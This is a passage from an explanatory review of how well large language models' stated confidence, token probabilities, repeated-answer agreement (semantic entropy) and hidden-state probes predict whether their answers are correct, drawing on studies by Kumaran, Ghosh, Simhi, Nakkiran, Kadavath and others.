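The median for the 0-to-100 scale leaves out Gemma 4's results on MMLU-Pro, where the model gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions.

At the lower end, the stated numbers ranked correct answers above incorrect ones hardly better than chance. When Kumaran combined the two stated measures with the token probability to predict correctness, the stated measures contributed a median of only about 2% of the explained variation beyond what the token probability already covered. For predicting the later decision, the more useful stated measure contributed a median of 34% on its own.

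A model's stated confidence can predict whether it abstains better than it predicts whether its answer is correct, even if that confidence is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Suppose the model abstains whenever its stated confidence is below 60%. Confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, because nothing else affects the decision. It predicts correctness less well, because some answers with 80% confidence are wrong and some with 40% are right. The gap alone therefore can't show that stated confidence reflects anything besides evidence about the answer.

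To test whether stated confidence is just a noisy copy of the evidence in the token probability, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from the token probability and kept the part of each stated value that the line missed. If stated confidence were only a noisy copy, this remainder would predict nothing. For the labelled scale, the remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. In the reverse analysis, the part of the token probability that stated confidence missed still predicted both correctness, with an AUROC of 0.69, and the decision, with an AUROC of 0.63. Each measure therefore helps predict the decision beyond what the other can, but only the token probability also helps predict correctness in this way.

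The wording of the Phase 2 prompt had little effect on this pattern. The standard version warned the model that some questions had no correct option and told it to abstain if in doubt. Without that warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but labelled confidence still had a larger gap than token probability in all eight combinations.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects "commit-readiness", the model's disposition to go ahead with an answer. The experiment's design somewhat favours this conclusion. The confidence question and the commit-or-abstain question have nearly the same layout, with the question, the options and the line "Your previous answer", whereas the token probability comes from the answering step. A model's replies to two similar prompts will tend to agree, whatever they measure. This objection weakens Kumaran's interpretation more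 than the practical result. In these four models, stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, and token probabilities were a better one.

If a model gives a deadline for reporting a data breach and says it is "95%" sure, the user learns much more about how the model would respond if asked whether to send the answer than about whether the deadline is correct.

### The state behind the number

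Kumaran also examined the internal states of two of the models. In Gemma 4 31B, he recorded the hidden state at the token just after the SimpleQA answer, before the model had received the commit-or-abstain prompt. He trained one probe to predict from this state whether the answer was correct, and another to predict whether the model would later commit to it. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of about 0.66, compared with 0.94 for the decision probe.

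At the end of the question, before the answer, the two probes peaked at only 0.53 and 0.68, so most of the information about the later decision appears after the answer. Scores along the decision probe's direction formed two separate clusters. The smaller one held 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained.

The two probes' directions were almost at right angles (a cosine similarity of −0.01, where 1 would mean the same direction), so a hidden state far along the "will commit" direction was not systematically further along the "is correct" direction. Gemma 3 27B showed the same broad pattern. Cacioli also cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, which found that the directions for calibration and stated confidence were nearly perpendicular.

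Probes show only that information is present in the hidden states. To test whether it affects behavior, Kumaran took the difference between the average hidden states for high and low stated confidence. He removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token probability, then added the rest to Gemma 4's hidden states as the model was deciding whether to commit to an answer. Pushing towards low confidence made the model abstain more often on 200 held-out questions. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. He did not try this on Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate cleanly. The causal evidence comes from one model and one set of questions.

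### Numbers near the top of the scale

Models often state near-maximum confidence even when they are wrong, and Gemma 4's long run of 100s on MMLU-Pro is an extreme case. In Cacioli's tests on 1,000 trivia questions, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time but was right only 57.2% of the time. The AUROC was 0.554. Accepting only the answers given with near-maximum confidence would keep almost all of them, including nearly all the wrong ones.

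Internal measures from the same model predicted correctness better than its stated confidence did. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701, and probes on its hidden states had AUROCs between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on which states they read. The low AUROC for stated confidence was therefore at least partly due to how the model reported its confidence.

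In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on several tasks. Stated confidence was most misleading on MMLU-Pro, where the models were guessing and got between 16 and 29% of questions right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token probabilities, which better reflected the guessing. On easier tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, neither stated confidence nor token probability was consistently better calibrated.

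A program can use a stated confidence only if it can find the number in the reply, and the same audit found that this depended on the wording of the task prompt. With one wording, fewer than 5% of Mistral-7B's replies contained a readable confidence value on three of the five datasets. With other wordings, the share ranged from 29 to 100%. An evaluation that drops the unreadable replies measures calibration only on the questions that got a readable value under that wording, and averaging over wordings hides how badly one wording failed.

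### Different prompts, different scores

If stated confidence measured one underlying quantity, different ways of asking for it should at least rank the answers similarly. Ghosh and colleagues chose this test before collecting data. They asked five Qwen2.5 models for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA, and through the answer-or-pass wager. To pass, each pair of formats needed a rank correlation of at least 0.60.

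| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and wager | −0.069 |
| Label and wager | 0.247 |

The correlations involving the number are low partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But this clustering doesn't explain the inconsistency between the replies. A model with a real 90% chance of being right should always take the wager, since the break-even point is two-thirds, yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more.

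A confidence cut-off applies only to the prompt it was set for. If answers above 95 are usually right when the model replies with a number, that finding doesn't carry over to a prompt with labels, even for the same model and questions. The models tested were small, with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights, and all from one family, so larger ones may well be more consistent across prompts. Between the two formats Kumaran compared, the choice of scale made no significant difference to the average decision–truth gap, but the two scales could still rank individual answers differently.

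### Low calibration error without much information

Ghosh and colleagues also found a case where stated confidence looked better than it was. They turned the labels into probabilities, recalibrated them for each model and type of question, and compared the result with a probe and with agreement among samples. On the 842 questions with all three signals, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error.

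To see how much each signal told them, they used a standard way of splitting the Brier score into parts. If ā is overall accuracy, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}(b) - \bar{a}\right)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{a}(1-\bar{a})$$

which is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. The reliability term is a calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far accuracy in the separate bins departs from the overall average, so higher is better. The last term depends only on how often the model is right. Model A has a reliability term of 0 because its confidence matches its accuracy, and a resolution of 0 because all its answers share one bin. That leaves 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, its Brier score.

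| Signal, on the same 842 questions | Calibration error (ECE) | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the calibration error of agreement among samples, but also half the resolution. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, and most of the recalibrated confidence values were near that figure. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type, no value exceeded 50%, so no answer there was rated more likely right than wrong, despite the excellent calibration error. Agreement was less well calibrated but had the best Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

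The models' stated confidence can be crowded near the top of the scale, but recalibration can still bring it close to the average accuracy. If answers labeled CERTAIN are right 30% of the time, recalibration turns that label into a confidence of about 30%. This matches accuracy well, but the label was uninformative before recalibration and remains so afterward. The 842 questions come from only 10 of the study's 30 combinations, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

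### Reasoning models and better reports

In 2023 Tian and others reported that models trained on human ratings could state confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, although Cacioli notes that simple prompts still produced overconfident numbers. Tian's finding concerns calibration rather than ranking, so it is compatible with Kumaran's result that token probabilities rank answers better.

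Models that generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer seem to state their confidence more accurately. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compares such models with non-reasoning counterparts, and Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning and non-reasoning models received the same instructions: solve the problem step by step, assess the confidence step by step, then choose one of ten levels. The reasoning models' stated confidence was more accurate. The researchers chose the setup so that this advantage would not merely reflect a higher share of correct answers, the problem that makes HLE scores hard to compare over time.

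*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee et al., 2025) found clearly lower calibration errors on HLE for these two reasoning models than for earlier models. But calibration error varied widely, even between models with similar accuracy. On the August 2025 HLE leaderboard, one entry with 20.3% accuracy had a calibration error of 34, while another with 21.6% accuracy had an error of 72.

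Kumaran's experiments are the most detailed on newer reasoning models. He ran Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on four tests, including HLE and SuperGPQA, a hard set of graduate-level questions. Stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.77, compared with a maximum of 0.68 for the models that answered directly. It also beat the token probability in four of the seven combinations where he could measure both.

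That comparison slightly favors stated confidence, because token probabilities are harder to use in these models. The reasoning has usually reached an answer by the time it ends, so the final token gets a very high probability even if the earlier steps were doubtful. Kumaran therefore read the probabilities shortly before the end of the reasoning on some tests and just after it on others. For Gemini on SuperGPQA, both readings were weak baselines, with an AUROC of about 0.52 for the earlier one and 0.58 for the later one.

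Stated confidence remained tied to the later decision even with reasoning. It predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of reasoning model and test, with a median gap of +0.16, about the same as without reasoning. Part of an AUROC of 0.77 may come merely from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

Developers can change the confidence a model states by rewarding calibrated numbers during post-training or by training it on examples of suitable confidence. Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence number based on how many of the ten answers were correct. He first used only questions the model usually got right, so nearly all the examples had high numbers, and the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he added the questions it usually got wrong, the AUROC on new trivia questions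 rose to 0.774.

The improved model stated almost only two confidence levels, 5% and 95%. It was right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but exaggerated the difference. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 7.5 percentage points. On MMLU, which was not used in training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

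## Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers

In Kumaran's tests of models that answered directly, token probabilities were better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But each probability applies to a single token, so it doesn't directly measure what users want to know, which is how likely a claim is to be correct.

### From tokens to a score for the answer

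In a multiple-choice test, the answer can be a single letter, and the probability of that letter serves as the confidence score. For free-text answers, some researchers average over all the tokens, and others use only the first one. The first token is a poor measure when the reply opens with "The answer is", because the probability of "The" has almost nothing to do with the fact in question. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, therefore skip a list of such openers before measuring the probability.

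Skipping openers doesn't solve the problem of different wordings. Suppose a model that gets a question about France's capital gives a probability of 0.50 to "Paris", 0.30 to "It's Paris", 0.15 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.05 to everything else. No single string scores above 0.50, yet the model will name Paris 95% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define the probability of a meaning k as the sum over all the strings that express it:

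$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(z) = k} P(z \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, and B maps each possible answer z to a meaning. Nobody can list every answer, so the researchers sample many and count how often each meaning comes up. Agreement among the samples estimates the sum.

Another way around the wording problem is to ask the model whether its answer is true. The model receives its proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the probability it assigns to "(A)" is the score, known as P(True). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, and the Anthropic study shaped much of the later research.

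### Calibration before post-training

Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion weights, nearly always before post-training. When the questions listed lettered answer options, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases.

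The results depended heavily on the format of the questions. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell and calibration got much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The good results therefore showed that the models could compare the options they were given. An open question comes with no list of options, and the answer the model considers may be wrong, as all the other options are when "none of the above" is correct.

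The P(True) test was closer to that situation. Answers that the 52-billion-weight model rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. But the scores were poorly calibrated, and mostly near 50%, unless the prompt included worked examples. Showing the model several of its own attempts also improved its judgments on short-answer tasks, but did less for long ones such as writing code. In one illustration of this method, the model judges "James Monroe" as the third US president after seeing five sampled answers, two of which are "Thomas Jefferson". Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from elsewhere. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and others that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as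 their own than when the user supplies it.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic and 0.61 on completing stories. The model ranked arithmetic questions well by how likely it was to get them right, but its probabilities were far off, with a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 when the training included arithmetic.

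It isn't obvious why predicting text should give calibrated probabilities at all. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the penalty used in pre-training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. Take a group of questions on which the model gives its favorite answer 70%, although that answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting just right and wrong, the average penalty is

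$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered its 70% to 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.673, and no other value would do better. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model's confidence in its most likely meaning is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They then assume that pre-training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. This adjustment should be easy if the model can predict, before the first token, how often it will give each answer. That prediction doesn't require the model to know whether any of the answers are true.

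Researchers ran over 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families, drawing 50 answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including some with fewer than a billion weights. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

The argument applies only if the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training text, so it may not cover specialist questions in a narrow field with few documents. Calibration of this kind also doesn't protect against misconceptions that are common in the training text.

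### What post-training does to the probabilities

Some post-training methods reward the model for correct or popular answers. Suppose that on a group of similar questions answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that gives A in 70% of its replies and B in the rest will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always gives A, it will be right 70% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability the model gives A towards 1, although A is still wrong 30% of the time.

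In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's calibration error on a subset of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterward. Both figures are based on the probabilities of all four answer options, so they are not directly comparable with errors computed only from the chosen answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of post-training caused the miscalibration. The pretrained version and a version further trained on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. The third version, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because training on example answers uses the same penalty as pre-training and DPO does not.

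Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences looked very miscalibrated, but that dividing its token scores by 2.5 before applying the softmax largely fixed the problem on three tests. The divisor is called the temperature. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76 and one of 0.99 to 0.86. This doesn't change the order of such answers, so the AUROC stays the same. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that a single divisor can't correct.

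Recent work has tried further training instead. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of Llama 3.1 8B was significantly overconfident after DPO and that fine-tuning brought its calibration error back down. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. Learning from examples gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and a calibration error of 0.034, even though the model's original training had ended with reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because the model got more answers right. The training data covered all seven benchmark tasks in the evaluation, so the figures are for kinds of questions the model had trained on.

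Models that reason before answering can also be underconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues let pretrained models reason through grade-school math problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. A user who saw the same answer in four out of ten runs might wrongly discard it. After post-training, models that reasoned were still underconfident on these problems but overconfident on harder competition-level problems.

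### Chat models still rank their answers

A miscalibrated probability can still rank answers well, as Model B's did. Plaut and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using 14 chat models, five multiple-choice datasets and two wordings of the prompt. They scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. Most models were clearly overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not significantly better calibrated than the rest (a correlation of −0.21). But the more accurate models also tended to have higher AUROCs (a correlation of 0.83).

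They also used confidence to decide when a model should abstain. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and abstaining scored zero. For each model, they chose the confidence cut-off that scored best on 20 graded questions and applied it to the rest. The table shows scores per 100 questions for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Score when answering everything | Score with the cut-off |
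| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 | −112.9 | −2.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 0.757 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Falcon's large improvement comes from abstaining on almost every question, which doesn't require probabilities. Comparing SOLAR with GPT-3.5 Turbo is more informative. They answered the same share of questions correctly, but the cut-off gained about 8 points for SOLAR and 25 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. Accuracy and AUROC tend to rise together, but models with the same accuracy can differ in AUROC, so a developer would have to measure it for the model in use.

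How well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones also depends on the kind of question. On WinoGrande, where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, the average AUROC was only 0.58, compared with 0.67 to 0.72 on the other four datasets. The models' accuracy on WinoGrande was typical, so the low AUROC wasn't due to unusually hard questions.

An older result seems to conflict with the finding that calibration doesn't improve with ability. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that among GPT-4's answers to US medical licensing questions with an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. The paper suggested that calibration might improve with scale, but two models from one company aren't enough to establish a trend, and the 14-model comparison didn't show one.

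### Who can get the probabilities

Plaut and colleagues could include GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for both in 2024. Probabilities are less consistently available for current commercial models. Users report that OpenAI's interface returns them for only some models, and Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for them. Anyone with the hardware can compute every probability for models with published weights, such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and many Qwen models.

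Someone who can't see the token probabilities can still ask the question several times and compare the answers. Each attempt has to be a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. The system must also sample its tokens at random. If it always picks the most probable token, ten runs will usually agree even when the model is uncertain.

### Counting answers by meaning

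Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty using its repeated answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another run might well give a different one (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, *Nature*, 2024).

The procedure begins by drawing, say, ten answers to the same question. A second program then groups them by meaning. It compares answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Finally, the entropy is computed from each group's share of the answers:

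$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose that seven answers say Canberra, two say Sydney and one says Melbourne. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and

$$H = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Ten different answers would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, even if they are all wrong, because the formula doesn't include the correct answer.

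Entropy and the share of the most common answer can give different rankings of which question is riskier. If ten answers split five to five, the entropy is 0.69. If six agree and the other four all differ, it is 1.23, which indicates more uncertainty even though the most common answer has a larger share. The result also depends on the formula. Simhi and colleagues' version takes a plain average of −ln p over the groups, which gives about 1.42 for the Canberra example instead of 0.80, so a cut-off chosen for one version can't be used with the other.

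Ten is also a small sample. A model that gives a different answer 20% of the time still has about an 11% chance of producing ten identical replies. Ten identical replies show only that the model probably gives a different answer less than about a quarter of the time.

The grouping step can fail too. For the data-breach question, "within 72 hours of becoming aware of it" and "within 72 hours of the breach" look almost the same but set different deadlines. A program that merges them will report agreement even though the model's answers differ on when the 72 hours begin.

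Semantic entropy is attractive mainly because it needs no graded answers, so Farquhar and colleagues present it as suitable for new questions to which even people may not know the answer. A medical review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on token probabilities, in short answers and longer texts, and that it raised accuracy when the system answered selectively.

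Later comparisons are more mixed. Agreement among samples had the best Brier score in Ghosh and colleagues' tests of small models. But Simhi and colleagues used three measures to filter out errors on questions that the models could answer, and the one based on the diversity of repeated samples let through more errors than either the probability of the first token or predictive entropy, which measures how unpredictable the whole output is. Repeated sampling is poorly suited to catching errors of this kind.

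### Wrong answers with high certainty

Confabulations are detectable because the model's answers vary. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time with a high probability. The simplest cause is that it learned something false. Simhi and colleagues studied whether this also happens when the model is able to give the right answer. The later and larger of their two studies is *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025).

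To measure knowledge, the researchers showed the model three example questions and then asked each test question six times, once using the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. A model counted as knowing an answer if all six of its responses matched the reference answer. Three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) knew about 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and 31% in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The models got most of the remaining questions wrong all six times.

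The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, some imitated a hesitant user, and one was a carefully engineered prompt like one a developer might write. The models got 4 to 14% of the known questions wrong this time. For example, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

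Six correct answers to a single prompt may not show that a model knows the answer, so the researchers tested the labels by shifting the models' hidden states in the direction that separated correct from incorrect answers. This corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7% of those on unknown ones. Correct answers were therefore easier to recover for known questions, as expected if the labels reflect what the models know.

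They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the cut-off for "certain" where it best separated correct from incorrect answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Across models, datasets and measures, 9 to 43% of the errors on known questions were classed as certain. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

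| Share of errors on known questions that were high-certainty | TriviaQA, before | TriviaQA, after | Natural Questions, before | Natural Questions, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

The "up to 43%" figure is a share of the errors on questions the model could answer correctly, not of all answers or all errors. With ordinary prompts, Mistral gave wrong answers to about 5% of such questions in TriviaQA and about 9% in Natural Questions. By the first-token measure, high-certainty errors then come to roughly 1% and 4% of those questions. The studies didn't count confident errors on questions the model couldn't answer at all, which someone relying on a cut-off would also encounter.

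Any imperfect signal will put some wrong answers above the cut-off, so a few high-certainty errors could be due to chance. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced such errors under different prompts. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the high-certainty errors from two prompts overlapped by about 41% by the first-token measure, compared with 14% for random selections of errors of the same size. Chance in where the cut-off fell would not produce this pattern. Something about these questions leads the model to a confident wrong answer, perhaps partly because the error looks like ordinary recall inside the model.

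Confident errors persisted after instruction tuning. Some shares in the table fall, but the researchers fitted a new cut-off to each model, and a higher cut-off can hide a general rise in certainty. About 20% of Mistral's errors had a raw probability of at least 0.5 before tuning, and about 20% had one of at least 0.9 afterwards. With a fixed cut-off of 0.9, a user would therefore see many more confident errors from the tuned model.

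A larger model didn't help either, since the errors of Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights were as certain as those of the 9-billion version, or slightly more so. Even the larger version is far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026, which may make fewer such errors on trivia. Plaut and colleagues' results suggest that the probabilities of better models rank answers better on average, but a few confident errors can remain among the highest-ranked answers, as with Model C.

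Raising the cut-off catches more high-certainty errors but also rejects more correct answers. Many correct answers had low certainty, even on questions whose answers the models had learned. The filters based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on high-certainty errors, while probes on hidden states lost less performance.

### Asking a different model

If a model repeats its own mistakes, comparing its answers with a second model's might reveal them. Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 four-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4, and they will choose the same wrong option on only one or two of those. When they agree, the answer is right about 98% of the time. If instead they share 10 wrong answers and their other errors fall on different questions, they agree on 80 questions and are right on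 70 of them. That is about 88%, only a little better than the 80% either model gets alone.

In the HACK study, Simhi and colleagues measured how far real models' errors are from independent. They examined questions that two models both knew but at least one got wrong under a new prompt. Both models failed on only 9 to 16% of these. For two prompts given to the same model, the overlap was 29 to 47%. Asking a different company's model would therefore expose more of these errors than rewording the question for the same model.

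Even so, the overlap between models was higher than chance would produce. If two models each failed independently on 5% of the questions, they would share less than 3% of their combined failures. At 14%, the highest failure rate in the study, they would share less than 8%. Some questions evidently cause more than one model to fail, although the models don't necessarily give the same wrong answer.

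Missing knowledge is probably a bigger source of shared errors. The three models knew the answers to many of the same questions, with an overlap of about 82% on TriviaQA and 64% on Natural Questions, so a second model will often lack the same knowledge as the first. If both learned the 48-hour deadline from the same widely copied web page, they will agree on it. Models trained from the same pretrained weights are an even weaker check on each other. They can have different names, as do the three versions of Mistral-7B that Nakkiran and colleagues compared.

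## Reading correctness from a model's hidden states

Token probabilities and repeated answers both come from the model's output, so they miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently and with high probability. The hidden states that produce this output contain many more numbers, some of which might indicate whether the answer is correct.

### How to build a probe

A researcher has the model answer questions that come with reference answers. A person, or more often a second model, compares each answer with the reference and labels it right or wrong. The researcher then picks one layer and one token position and records the hidden state there for every answer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) mainly used the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B and the token that marks the end of the answer, which gives a list of 3,584 numbers for each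 answer.

A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top h + b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, θ the list of weights and b the constant. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the probe had weights of 1 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 1.0 and the score about 0.73.

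Training finds the weights and constant that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \left[ y_i \ln s(h_i) + (1 - y_i) \ln\left(1 - s(h_i)\right) \right] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term grows when right answers get low scores or wrong answers get high ones. The last term keeps the weights small, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit accidents of the training examples. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and states further along it get higher scores. Researchers therefore speak of a "truth direction" or a "correctness direction".

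The test uses questions that the probe didn't see in training. If answers to the same question appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could do well by recognising the question. A researcher who tries every layer also needs a separate set of questions for choosing the best one, since the layer that scores highest on the test set may do so by luck.

Running a trained probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the hidden states. Semantic entropy with ten samples requires the model to generate ten answers.

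### Three things a probe can predict

Researchers use the words "truth" and "correctness" for probes with quite different targets.

| Target | What the model has processed | What the score estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth of a given statement | A sentence someone else wrote, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | Whether the sentence is true |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | A question and the answer the model has just generated | Whether that answer is right |
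| Chance of success | The question alone | Whether the model will get it right |

A method that can tell true from false statements supplied to a model may not work on the model's own answers. The false statements in these tests are often obvious mismatches, such as a city paired with the wrong country. When a model makes its own mistake, it has assigned the wrong answer enough probability to generate it.

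Probes can predict quite well whether a model will succeed in some fields. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe on the hidden state at the last token of a programming task predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. A developer could use such a score to send hard tasks to a stronger model.

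But a score based only on the question is the same for every answer, so it can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model says "72 hours" in half its runs and "48 hours" in the other half, and one of them is correct, even a perfect probe of this kind would give both answers 50%.

Predicting whether a model's answer is correct may not require that model's own hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model would answer the same question correctly. In mathematics, these probes did as well as probes trained on the answering model's own states, and on factual questions they did about as well for two of the three models. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones and 75% of the mathematical ones. On questions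 that only one of two models got right, using a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of roughly 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. Most of the signal was therefore available from another model's hidden states, probably because it reflects how hard the question is.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times, and read their hidden states early in the reasoning, before the models had committed to an answer. After question difficulty was taken into account, the hidden states added little to predictions of which questions the models would answer correctly, but they could still distinguish the models' right answers from their wrong answers to the same question.

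### The early claims

Azizian and colleagues trace the method to a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell, who trained a small neural network on hidden states to predict whether statements were true. Azaria and Mitchell wrote true and false statements on several subjects, and a classifier trained on some subjects also worked on another. Levinstein and Herrmann later repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell by roughly 20% when they added negations.

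In 2023, Marks and Tegmark argued that a linear probe on a model's hidden states was enough to separate true statements from false ones. Their probes also worked on new topics and sentence structures, though on unfamiliar datasets they performed worse than probes trained on those datasets.

In 2024 Orgad and others probed models' hidden states for information about whether the models' own answers were correct. They found that this information was concentrated at particular tokens, and that a model could encode the correct answer internally while generating a wrong one. Their probes failed to generalize between datasets. Later work has studied how much models encode but don't output, and how well probes generalize.

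### Answers that the model ranks well but doesn't give

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give the most careful evidence that hidden states contain more factual information than the output. They measure knowledge by taking every pair of one correct and one plausible wrong answer to a question and counting how often the correct one gets the higher score:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a})\right]$$

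Ω is the set of pairs, S is the scoring method, and the indicator is 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. K is the AUROC for a single question, except that ties count as failures. If a score from hidden states gives a higher K than any score from the output, the model has "hidden knowledge" by the paper's definition.

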